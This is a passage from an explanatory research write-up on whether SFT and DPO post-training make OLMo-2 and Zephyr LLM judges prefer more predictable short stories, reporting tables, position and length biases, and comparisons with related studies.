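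| Zephyr base | 8.2 | +0.024 | −0.01 to 0.06 |
| Zephyr after SFT | 4.9 | +0.023 | −0.02 to 0.08 |
| Zephyr after DPO | 5.0 | +0.076 | −0.03 to 0.20 |

Post-training made both families' stories more predictable, Zephyr's much more than OLMo-2's, but it hardly changed the models' preference for predictable stories as judges. OLMo-2's preference grew by about half a percentage point between the base and final models, while Zephyr's estimated preference fell after DPO.

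The study used only ten prompts, so it could have missed a modest change. After seeing the results, Nik Khah and Bahreini calculated that the data could not rule out a shift towards predictable stories of up to 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 points for the pairs that differed most. OLMo-2's base judge favoured the predictable story by only two or three points, so its preference could have doubled without being detected.

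### The trouble with "creative"

The researchers originally planned to ask which story was more creative. Before trusting any judge, they checked whether it preferred a story to a copy with its words shuffled. The table gives the share of 60 such pairs in which each judge chose the intact story.

| Judge | Asked which is better | Asked which is more creative |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 100% | 95% |
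| OLMo-2 after SFT | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 after DPO | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 final | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr base | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr after SFT | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr after DPO | 98% | 40% |

Most of the trained judges defaulted to "A" whichever story came first. Zephyr after SFT confidently chose the scrambled words, perhaps because it treated "creative" as "unusual". A preference for predictable text would have led it to reject them. Adding each model's usual chat formatting to the question didn't help the two SFT judges, but replacing "creative" with "better" did.

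Training also strengthened other biases. When asked about creativity, OLMo-2's judges came to favour the story in one position more strongly, and both families' judges increasingly favoured longer stories. When asked which story was better, Zephyr's judges again increasingly favoured longer stories, but OLMo-2's increasingly favoured shorter ones. OLMo-2's judges may have been penalising unfinished stories, because the researchers had cut off every story at 220 tokens and some of the longest ended mid-sentence.

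### Why predictability is hard to isolate

The two stories in each pair came from different stages of training. Later stages wrote more predictably, so a judge that disliked predictable stories would be hard to distinguish from one that disliked stories by trained models. When the researchers limited the regression to longer stories and added the difference in stage, the slopes for OLMo-2's trained judges changed sign in some versions. The researchers therefore don't claim that the judges like or dislike predictable writing, and report only that they didn't detect the expected change.

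They then tried to produce pairs of stories by a single model, Zephyr after DPO, that were equally good but differed in predictability. Asking for an improbable story didn't work. The results were longer and, if anything, slightly more predictable, possibly because the model chose familiar subjects such as apocalypses and last calls. Raising the temperature, which makes a model choose unlikely tokens more often, did make the stories less predictable but damaged some of them. In one, a map shows a river that "hasn't existed for centuries", and the river is later missing from the same map. They also tried selecting the least predictable of the model's ordinary stories, but some of those had broken logic too.

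The two researchers rated eight of these pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable one in six. They didn't run any judges on the pairs, because a judge that made the same choices might have been responding to coherence rather than predictability. The earlier evidence from Wataoka and colleagues has the same problem. If unpredictable answers are more often muddled, a judge may be right to reject them, and may do so more reliably than casual voters.

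### One cause or two

The results count against the idea that both habits come from one thing learned in preference training. To an outside reader, the stories became more predictable during SFT, before either family had any preference training, and DPO did not make them more predictable still. Typicality bias among raters therefore can't directly explain the change, though it could have contributed indirectly if the fine-tuning examples came from other models that had already learned from raters.

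DPO did change the writing in another way. For each story, Nik Khah and Bahreini subtracted its surprise under the family's base model from its surprise under the finished model. A negative result means that training made such stories easier for the family to predict. For OLMo-2, the average was +0.43 for stories by the base model, −0.12 after SFT and −0.57 after DPO. Zephyr's averages fell in the same order. Models predict their own writing well, which exaggerates the contrast between the first and last stages, but neither scoring model wrote OLMo-2's SFT and DPO stories.

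A model family can therefore become much better at predicting text in its own style without its judges favoring predictable stories noticeably more. This is possible because DPO trains a model to write the answers that raters chose, which needn't change how the model picks the better of two answers when it acts as a judge.

Any preference for predictable text in judges might instead come from pretraining, in which models learn to predict text. Wataoka and colleagues mention this possibility. OLMo-2's base judge, which had no training after pretraining, was the only judge whose preference for predictable stories was statistically distinguishable from zero. But its interval only narrowly excludes zero, and Zephyr's base judge showed no such preference.

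Nik Khah and Bahreini left part of the original hypothesis untested. Wataoka and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to the judge itself, whereas Nik Khah and Bahreini used base models to measure predictability for all the judges, including the trained ones. Training could have led a judge to prefer text that it now finds predictable, and a base model's scores might not reveal that preference. No judge read stories by its own model family, so the study doesn't test self-preference. It also lacks human choices on the same pairs, so it can't show whether any of the slopes are biases.

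### Evidence from larger judges

Small models may also be a poor guide to the larger judges that developers use. Tutone and colleagues report that Llama 3.3 70B tended to give higher scores to stories with lower perplexity on all 11 qualities they measured, which is some evidence that it favours predictable stories. The relationship was moderate for novelty and originality, which one might expect to rise with unpredictability, and weak for creativity and surprise. They say the perplexity came from the same model as the scores, but in their methods section they name the smaller Llama 3 8B.

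People also seem to prefer predictable stories, but only weakly. The strongest correlations between their ratings and perplexity were −0.23 for effectiveness and −0.21 for elaboration.

The correlations between perplexity and the judge's scores may also reflect the difference between human and AI stories. Llama gave every AI story a perfect score for originality, so predictability can't have affected how it scored them on that measure. If the AI stories were also more predictable than the human ones, higher perplexity would correlate with lower scores even if the judge was responding to polish or grammar. A correlation among the human stories alone would be better evidence that the judge prefers predictable text.

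The strongest evidence against the hypothesis that judges prefer predictable text comes from *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, whose LLM judge preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 of 60 pairs. The researchers measured the stories' perplexity under Llama 3.1 70B, one of the models that made up the judge, and the reasoning model's story was less predictable in all 60 pairs. GPT-5's stories had an average perplexity of 16.3, against 9.5 for GPT-4o's, and DeepSeek-R1's averaged 8.9, against 5.1 for DeepSeek-V3's. A judge that chose mainly by predictability would have picked the other story nearly every time.

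This rules out familiarity as the main reason for that judge's verdicts, but it could still be a minor influence. Average surprise differed by about 0.55 within the pairs, so a judge with the slope of OLMo-2's final model would favour the more predictable story by about four percentage points. A stronger liking for something else in the reasoning models' stories could easily outweigh that. Llama may likewise have favoured AI stories over Reddit posts for a quality that often goes with predictability but doesn't depend on it.

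To test that, researchers would need unpredictable stories that are as coherent as predictable ones. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest generating them with a stronger model, or using human-written stories that people have already rated for quality. If judges then chose the predictable story more often than readers did on the same pairs, broken plots would be unlikely to be the reason.
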